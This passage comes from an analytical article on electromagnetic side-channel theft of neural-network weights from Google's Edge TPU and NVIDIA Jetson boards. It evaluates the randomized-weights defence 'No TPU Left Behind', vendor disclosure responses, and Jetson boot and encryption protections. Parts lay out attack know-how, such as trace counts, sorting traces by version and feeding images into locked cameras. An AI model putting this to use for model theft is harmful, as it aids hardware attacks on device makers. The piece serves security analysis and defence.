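The task loss measures how badly the network classifies the images, and λ sets how heavily training penalises similarity. The researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Its limited range helps training to converge. (The paper's own formula has a minus sign before λ, which taken literally would reward similarity. TensorFlow's built-in cosine loss is negative for similar lists, which probably explains the sign.)

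### Choosing a version without an "if"

Most programs would select a version with an "if" statement, but the Edge TPU's compiler rejected every such statement the researchers tried. They used multiplication instead. The model stores the versions together and receives a one-hot list, which has a 1 in the position of the chosen version and 0 everywhere else. With three versions X, Y and Z, the list [0, 1, 0] selects the second:

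0 × X + 1 × Y + 0 × Z = Y

This works for dense layers. For convolutions, the compiler accepts only weights that are fixed in advance, so the chip cannot choose between versions during a run. It has to compute the convolution with every version, in random order, then multiply the outputs by the one-hot list and add them up. With three versions, the chip computes three convolutions and discards two of the outputs.

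A developer could instead compile each combination as a separate model and switch between them, but ten layers with two versions each would need 1,024 models. Switching would also be slow because the chip would have to reload weights each time. Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler* explains that when models are compiled individually, only one at a time can keep its weights in the chip's memory.

### How far the leakage should fall

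The researchers measured leakage with a form of TVLA that varies the input instead of the weights. One set of traces comes from running the same input repeatedly, the other from random inputs.

Random versions lower the t-value by adding scatter. Suppose that, for the fixed input, one version produces a signal of 10 and the other a signal of 14, and each runs half the time. The average is 12, the same as for a single version halfway between them, but the signal now has a variance of 4 even without noise. The averages of the two sets stay about as far apart as before, while the scatter in the denominator of Welch's t grows. The researchers derive this bound:

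t ≤ t_1 / √( ((V − 1)/V) × (A/B) × d² + 1 )

- t is the t-value of the protected layer, and t_1 is its t-value without the defence.
- V is the number of versions.
- d is the distance between the two most similar versions, calculated by squaring the difference between each pair of corresponding weights, adding up the squares and taking the square root.
- A measures how much scatter the differences between versions add, and B measures the scatter already present from noise and varying inputs. The formula needs only their ratio.

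A developer can find the ratio by measuring the layer once without the defence and once with two versions. If t_2 is the second result, then

(A/B) × d² = 2 × ((t_1/t_2)² − 1)

The researchers tested a small network for handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, a dense layer of 100 nodes and a second dense layer of 10. With two versions, the second layer's highest t-value fell from 312 to 101. The ratio 312/101 squared is 9.54, so (A/B) × d² is about 17.1. The formula then gives:

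| Versions | Distance between versions | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 312 (measured) |
| 2 | d | 101 (measured) |
| 4 | d | 84 |
| 8 | d | 78 |
| Unlimited | d | 73 |
| 8 | about 18 × d | 4.5 |

Adding versions helps little, because (V − 1)/V can only rise from one half towards one. Resistance grows quadratically as the versions move further apart, whereas size and running time grow linearly with the number of versions. The researchers therefore combine the effects of two different changes when they describe a quadratic gain in resistance for a linear increase in size and running time.

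It may not be possible to move the versions 18 times further apart. If eight lists of weights all have the same length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), they can't all be more than about 1.5 times that length from each other. An 18-fold increase is therefore possible only if the original two versions were at most about 8 percent of that length apart, or if the weights get larger. Larger weights may not help on this chip, because the conversion to 8 bits rescales them to the same range of whole numbers.

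The formula is also less certain than the ≤ sign suggests. Its derivation assumes the differences between versions are small, but strong protection requires large ones. One step uses the most scatter that a given distance can cause, but an upper limit on t requires the least, which can be zero. For example, two versions that differ only in weights that multiply blank pixels may be far apart and still produce the same signal.

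For the first layer of the digit network, the t-value fell only from 155 to 152. At a constant distance, the formula predicts a further fall of only about 3, to 149, even with unlimited versions. The researchers report that results for three to eight versions of this layer followed the prediction, with an average error of about 7. Because that error is more than twice the predicted further fall, the agreement is weak evidence for the formula.

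### Accuracy, speed and memory

The 2026 revision reports an accuracy change of less than 1 percent. In the 2025 version, which used a simpler training method without the diversity term, the same digit network's accuracy fell from 97.35 to 95.89 percent. These tasks are easy, and accuracy might fall more on a harder one when every layer has to work with several others.

EfficientNet took 3.17 times as long to run with the defence. The researchers protected only its first two convolutional layers, with three versions of each. Those two layers alone should take slightly more than three times as long, since the chip computes each three times and then selects a result. If the figure is for the whole network, something else must be slowing it down, because tripling the work of two layers would not normally triple the total.

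One possible cause is an operation that the chip does not support. Axis' *Optimization Tips*, a guide for developers of network camera software, warns that such an operation and everything after it run on the main processor instead. An extra selection step that the compiler could not handle would therefore slow down every later layer.

Memory limits how many layers a developer can protect. The camera maker JeVois puts the chip's memory for weights at about 6.5 megabytes and warns that larger models have to load and unload weights constantly. A network with 5.3 million 8-bit weights, the size of EfficientNet-B0, fits, but storing two versions of every layer would take about 10.6 megabytes. Protecting only some layers saves space, but the weights in the other layers stay fixed.

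### What the measurements show

In most of the published measurements, the protected layers still leak far above the threshold of 4.5:

| Network | Layer | Versions | Traces | t-value without defence | t-value with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | First dense | 2 | 100,000 | 155 | 152 |
| Digit classifier | Second dense | 2 | 100,000 | 312 | 101 |
| Photo classifier | First convolution | 2 | 20,000 | 207 | 186 |
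| Photo classifier | Second convolution | 2 | 20,000 | 542 | 280 |
| Photo classifier | Dense layers | 2 | 20,000 | 272 | 20 |
| EfficientNet | First convolution | 3 | 20,000 | 511 | 146 |
| EfficientNet | Second convolution | 3 | 20,000 | 285 | 146 |
| EfficientNet | Third convolution (unprotected) | 1 | 20,000 | 316 | 73 |

The first layer improved least in both small networks. For the photo classifier, the researchers attribute this to leakage that depends on the input. The chip has to load the image whichever weights it uses, and TVLA detects the difference between a fixed image and a random one. TVLA therefore can't measure how well the defence protects the first layer's weights, which is an important gap because attackers normally start with that layer.

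The t-value fell more at EfficientNet's third convolution than at either protected layer, although the third convolution's weights never changed. The random versions of the layers before it pass on different data in each run, even when the image is the same. More varied data can therefore lower a layer's t-value even if its weights stay the same.

The paper's strongest claim comes from a separate experiment that used eight versions and set λ to 12,500, compared with 0.3 for the digit classifier in the table. These settings brought the t-value below 4.5 for most of a network. According to the abstract, this kind of high-diversity configuration changes accuracy by less than 1 percent, but the table gives no accuracy for this experiment.

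The researchers used 20,000 traces here, compared with 100,000 for the digit classifier. If the two sets really differ, the t-value grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a t-value of 4.5 at 20,000 traces would become about 10 at 100,000. Similarly, the digit classifier's t-value of 312 would have been about 140 at 20,000 traces, and eight versions would have to be only 8 times further apart to reach the threshold, instead of 18 times.

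Attackers can collect far more traces than either number. Horvath and colleagues used up to 20 million on the Jetson Nano. A real difference that gives a t-value of 4 at 20,000 traces would give about 126 at 20 million.

### Would the defence stop an attack?

*No TPU Left Behind* relies on TVLA, which doesn't measure how many traces an attacker needs to recover a weight, so the effect on an attack has to be estimated. Narkthong and Xu tested their defence's effect directly by running CEMA with and without it.

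Suppose an attacker targets one of the V versions of a dense layer and treats the others as noise. That version runs in one out of V traces, so the correlation falls to about 1/V of its original value and the attacker needs about V² times as many traces, or 4 times as many for two versions and 64 times for eight. By this estimate, adding versions helps much more than the TVLA formula suggests. However, the attacker needs only one version of each layer, because the training makes every combination of versions work.

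Convolutions are easier to attack because the chip computes every version in each run, so the attacker can add up the signal from all the positions where a version might be running. This also adds up the noise, so the attack needs about V times as many traces, where V is the number of versions. For EfficientNet's protected layers, that is about three times as many.

The random choice may leak. Multiplying a set of weights by 0 produces only zeros, while multiplying it by 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and the two could look quite different in a trace. An attacker who can tell them apart can sort the traces by version and attack each group separately, much as earlier attackers did with shuffled networks. An attacker might also learn to recognise the versions through a profiled attack, training on a board they control as Fillo and colleagues did. No published work has tested either possibility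 on the Edge TPU.

The defender must also prevent the attacker from choosing the one-hot list, which the protected model receives as an extra input alongside the image. Under the threat model, the attacker can choose inputs, and one who could also choose this list would select the same version every time. In the 2025 experiments, fixing the random choice roughly doubled the t-values.

As of December 2026, no published attack appears to have extracted weights from an Edge TPU, with or without the defence. Kurian and colleagues recovered only the architecture, and Pankner and colleagues recovered inputs. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues listed weight extractions from CPUs, FPGAs and GPUs, but none from the Edge TPU. *No TPU Left Behind* gives an earlier extraction of EfficientNet weights as the reason for protecting that model's first two layers, but that attack was on a Jetson. It also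 cites two attacks on "TPU systolic-array-based accelerators", which Qaiss and colleagues classify as attacks on FPGAs.

The chip may be vulnerable even though no attack on it has been published. The high t-values show that its signals depend strongly on the data, and Qaiss and colleagues suggest that integer networks, the only kind the Edge TPU runs, may be easier to attack than floating-point ones. But without a working attack on the unprotected chip, nobody can say how many more traces an attacker would need with the defence in place.

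The defence also leaves the network's architecture exposed. To align their traces, the researchers located the protected networks' layers by template matching, much as *TPUXtract* does. Kurian and colleagues suggested dummy operations and random extra work on the chip to disrupt that attack, but did not test them. The defence is not meant to hide users' images either.

For a product already on the market, the developer has to retrain and recompile the network, then send it to customers as an update. But a thief can keep one device offline and attack the old model, so the update protects little if the new model does the same job.

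## How Google, NVIDIA and other vendors responded

Researchers told Google and NVIDIA about the leaks in their chips. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised customers to keep attackers away from the hardware. Google does not appear to have said anything publicly, and neither company appears to have announced a fix. Intel and AMD do not appear to have replied publicly to the attacks on the Neural Compute Stick 2 and the Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU).

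### What is on record

Kurian and colleagues write in *TPUXtract* that they reported the vulnerability to Google, but they give no date and describe no reply. They were clearly in touch with the company, because they thank six Google employees by name for feedback and discussions, and Google's Research Scholar program helped fund the project. One of the six, Mike Tunstall, had co-written a paper on online template attacks, the general technique behind *TPUXtract*. Google therefore had people who understood the attack well, but their feedback isn't evidence of whether the company regards the leak as a flaw in its product.

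In NC State's press release, Aysu said countermeasures were the next step. The defence that followed, *No TPU Left Behind*, came from NC State, not Google.

NVIDIA's response is known only from *BarraCUDA*, in which Horvath and colleagues report that the company acknowledged their findings and recommends that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. The paper doesn't identify the guidelines, and its disclosure statement doesn't mention a security bulletin. It concludes that protecting networks built with TensorRT in sensitive applications is still an open problem. NVIDIA does not appear to have commented publicly on *Kraken*, the later attack on its Tensor Cores.

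### How NVIDIA's policy applies to a leak like this

NVIDIA's vulnerability policy, dated February 2022, has no separate rule for attacks that need physical access. The company assigns a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, when it has resolved an issue in its product code and customers have to install the fix. In most cases it notifies customers once an update or a practical workaround exists. It doesn't promise to fix every issue or respond to every report.

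Physical access does affect the severity score. NVIDIA uses version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. For a flaw that exposes secrets but doesn't let the attacker change or disable anything, the base score is

score = 3.60 + 8.22 × V × C × 0.85 × 0.85, rounded up to one decimal place.

V is 0.2 if the attacker needs physical access and 0.85 if they can attack over a network. C is 0.44 for a difficult attack and 0.77 for an easy one. The two factors of 0.85 apply because the attacker needs neither an account nor a user's help. *BarraCUDA* would score about 4.2 by this formula, and the same leak over the internet would score 5.9. Both scores are medium severity. NVIDIA apparently usually publishes a security bulletin for flaws of that severity, so a low score alone would not explain why there isn't one for *BarraCUDA*.

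NVIDIA has dealt with other physical attacks on Jetson modules more formally. The Good Penguin's *Jetson Nano and PCI Screamer PCBs* describes an attack in which a malicious device plugged into a Jetson Nano's PCIe slot could read the main memory directly. The Good Penguin found the flaw while securing the board for a customer, and it received a CVE. A weakness in Jetson's boot firmware also received one in July 2025. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-23270*, it could expose sensitive information through a side channel to an attacker with physical access. NVIDIA evidently will treat a flaw as a vulnerability even if exploiting it involves a side channel or physical access.

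Under its policy, NVIDIA may issue a security notice before it has a complete set of patches if a flaw attracts a lot of public attention or attackers are likely to exploit it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August 2026, four days before researchers published their attack. Rowhammer attacks read one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The researchers say that only new hardware can fix the problem.

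| Weakness | Physical access needed? | NVIDIA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Memory access through the Jetson Nano's PCIe slot | Yes | CVE |
| Side channel in Jetson boot firmware, 2025 | Yes | CVE |
| Rowhammer attack on GPUs, 2026 | No | Security notice, no patch |
| Electromagnetic leakage of weights (*BarraCUDA*) | Yes | Acknowledgement and general advice |

The weight leak has no ready fix, unlike the first two cases, and it requires a probe at the chip, which the Rowhammer attack does not. This combination probably explains the milder response.

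### From the disk to the multiplier

A device maker can secure a Jetson quite thoroughly. The protections cover model weights as they move from the disk to the GPU, but not while the GPU is multiplying with them.

NVIDIA's *Security* says secure boot is meant to ensure that nobody can redirect or compromise the startup process. The device maker stores a fingerprint of its public key in the chip, which then accepts only startup code signed with the matching private key. The fingerprint is stored in fuses, which are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In an example from NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a fuse value of 1 can become 3 or 5 but not 4, because 4 would require changing the lowest bit back to 0. The device maker can also burn a fuse that disables JTAG, a debugging port that would otherwise let an engineer or a thief inspect the running system.

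The weights are in a file on the disk, which the maker can encrypt. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts* explains that each device derives its own passphrase inside a protected part of the processor, so the user doesn't have to type one. Someone who removes the storage chip gets only scrambled data. NVIDIA warns that encryption doesn't help if an attacker takes over a program on the running device or steals a login, because the system decrypts the disk for its own use. Electromagnetic attacks also target the device while it is using decrypted data, and they don't require a login.

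When the Orin Nano loads the network, it moves the weights from the disk to main memory and encrypts them again there. According to NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption*, Jetson Orin boards have encrypted main memory by default since a software release in January 2023, to stop attackers from reading data off the memory chips or their connections. The memory controller decrypts each value before passing it to the processor or GPU.

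Weights have to be decrypted before a GPU can compute with them, because conventional encryption doesn't preserve arithmetic. Multiplying an encrypted 3 by an encrypted 5, for example, doesn't give an encrypted 15. Once decrypted, each weight is an ordinary number in a GPU register. *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* both target the registers, where the running totals are unencrypted even if the maker encrypted the disk and memory.

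The survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok et al., 2025) also distinguishes attackers who can reach only the parts outside the chip, such as memory and data buses, from those who can attack structures on the chip directly. Memory encryption defends against the first group.

Moving sensitive code into the processor's protected area wouldn't solve the problem either. TrustZone, the Arm technology that separates trusted software from the rest of the system, protects against malicious software and misuse of debugging ports. However, Trusted Firmware's *Introduction to Physical protection for MCU developers* lists side channels among the attacks that TrustZone cannot address. The guide is written for microcontrollers, but the same limitation applies to larger chips because TrustZone controls which software may read a value and doesn't stop the circuits that process it from emitting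 radiation.

The original Jetson Nano has fewer of these protections. NVIDIA says the board's secure boot can block unauthorised startup code, but the company's guide to memory encryption doesn't cover the board. A user called asau asked on NVIDIA's developer forum whether it supports disk encryption (*Rootfs encryption with dm-crypt on Jetson Nano with eMMC variant*), and the answer, citing NVIDIA's own guide, was no. A device maker willing to do the extra work can still add disk encryption, as The Good Penguin did for its customer.

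### How a locked device would still hinder an attacker

These features can make an attack much less convenient, even though the chip still emits the same radiation. *TPUXtract* would be hindered most, because it relied on a command shell, a trigger pin and the freedom to run other networks. A camera maker could remove all three by turning on the Coral board's High Assurance Boot, encrypting the storage and disabling logins. Secure boot alone might not be enough, because it checks the code that starts the device but may not check every model file the device opens later.

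The attacker would then need a second, unlocked board for the templates. Zeroing the victim's weights, which is how the attack traces shortcuts between layers, would be even harder.

Locking a Jetson does less to prevent weight theft, because the attacker only needs the device to process known inputs. Encrypted storage would hide the compiled program, but an attacker who knows the architecture can compile a similar one with TensorRT and check whether its timing matches the victim's.

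The attacker also has to get inputs into the locked product. Holding pictures in front of the camera would be fast enough, since 20 million images, the most that *BarraCUDA* needed, would take just under eight days at 30 frames a second. But the attack requires exact pixel values, which the lens and sensor would alter slightly each time. It would also be hard to produce the exact zeros that attacks on 8-bit weights often require. A more practical approach might be to unplug the camera and feed digital images into its connector. Secure boot, disk encryption and memory encryption do not check where an image came from. Nobody has published such an attack on a locked product, so it's unclear how much extra work it would take.

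### When the locks fail

An attacker who can bypass a Jetson's secure boot has little reason to measure its electromagnetic emissions. In September 2026, Kaiser, of the security company ONEKEY, disclosed such a bypass for Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor modules in *Security Advisory*. ONEKEY had found the flaw during an audit. Someone with physical access could run their own commands early in the startup process, while the program that supplies the disk key was still answering requests, and so obtain the key and any model stored on the encrypted disk. Copying a model file takes minutes and yields every weight exactly, while the electromagnetic attacks take days and have never recovered a complete network from a Jetson.

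NVIDIA treated this flaw as a normal software bug. ONEKEY reported it on 20 May 2026, and NVIDIA opened a case two days later and confirmed the problem in June. By mid-August NVIDIA had a fix and asked for more time to warn its partners first. ONEKEY extended its deadline and published on 3 September, 106 days after the report. By then NVIDIA had released fixes for three of the four affected software branches. Kaiser calls the disk encryption design sound and blames a startup script, but also advises device makers facing skilled attackers to replace a default key in the chip with their own. A Jetson with factory settings is therefore less secure than a carefully configured one.

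Attackers can also target the hardware that enforces security protections. Researchers defeated the boot security on NVIDIA's older Tegra X2 chip by briefly disturbing its supply voltage.

### Who should keep the attacker away

NVIDIA's advice leaves physical security to its customers, and there is a reasonable case for this. A chip vendor doesn't know whether a module will end up in a locked factory or a toy. NVIDIA says in its vulnerability policy that its risk assessments average over many kinds of installation, and it encourages customers to assess the risk in their own. Countermeasures such as masking would slow down every user's network, including on devices that strangers can't physically access. The attacks also require expensive equipment and a lot of time.

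The researchers object that edge devices are sold to people who might attack them. Horvath and colleagues consider unrestricted physical access typical of such products, and Pankner and colleagues argue that this access allows attacks that would not be feasible in a data centre. Kaiser urges companies that use Jetson modules in robots, drones and industrial machines to take physical access seriously.

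Which side is right depends on who needs protection. NVIDIA's advice works well for a hospital that wants to keep its patients' scans private, because the hospital can lock the room. A company that sells smart cameras and wants to keep its neural network secret can't follow the advice, because buyers need physical access to the camera. The company can't easily protect the arithmetic either, since NVIDIA controls both the GPU and TensorRT.

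### The products today

The vendors differ in how much they could still change the attacked products. NVIDIA still updates the Orin Nano's software, with fixes in 2026, so it could deliver a countermeasure through TensorRT. AMD has an even better opportunity, because it could build protection into a revised DPU and deliver it to devices already in use, if the new design fit on the same FPGA. Intel has discontinued the Neural Compute Stick 2. Google can change the Edge TPU's compiler but not the circuits of the chips it has sold.

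Vendors don't appear to promise protection against electromagnetic attacks in their newer designs. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor encrypts its memory much as the Orin modules do, which leaves the GPU exposed in the same way. In October 2025 Google announced the Coral NPU, an open-source accelerator design for low-power devices. Its security plans centre on CHERI, which restricts the parts of memory a program can use. CHERI could keep a malicious app from reading a model, but it doesn't change the multipliers' electromagnetic emissions. Because the design is open, a chipmaker could add a countermeasure such as random ordering before manufacturing it, which buyers of the Edge TPU could not do.
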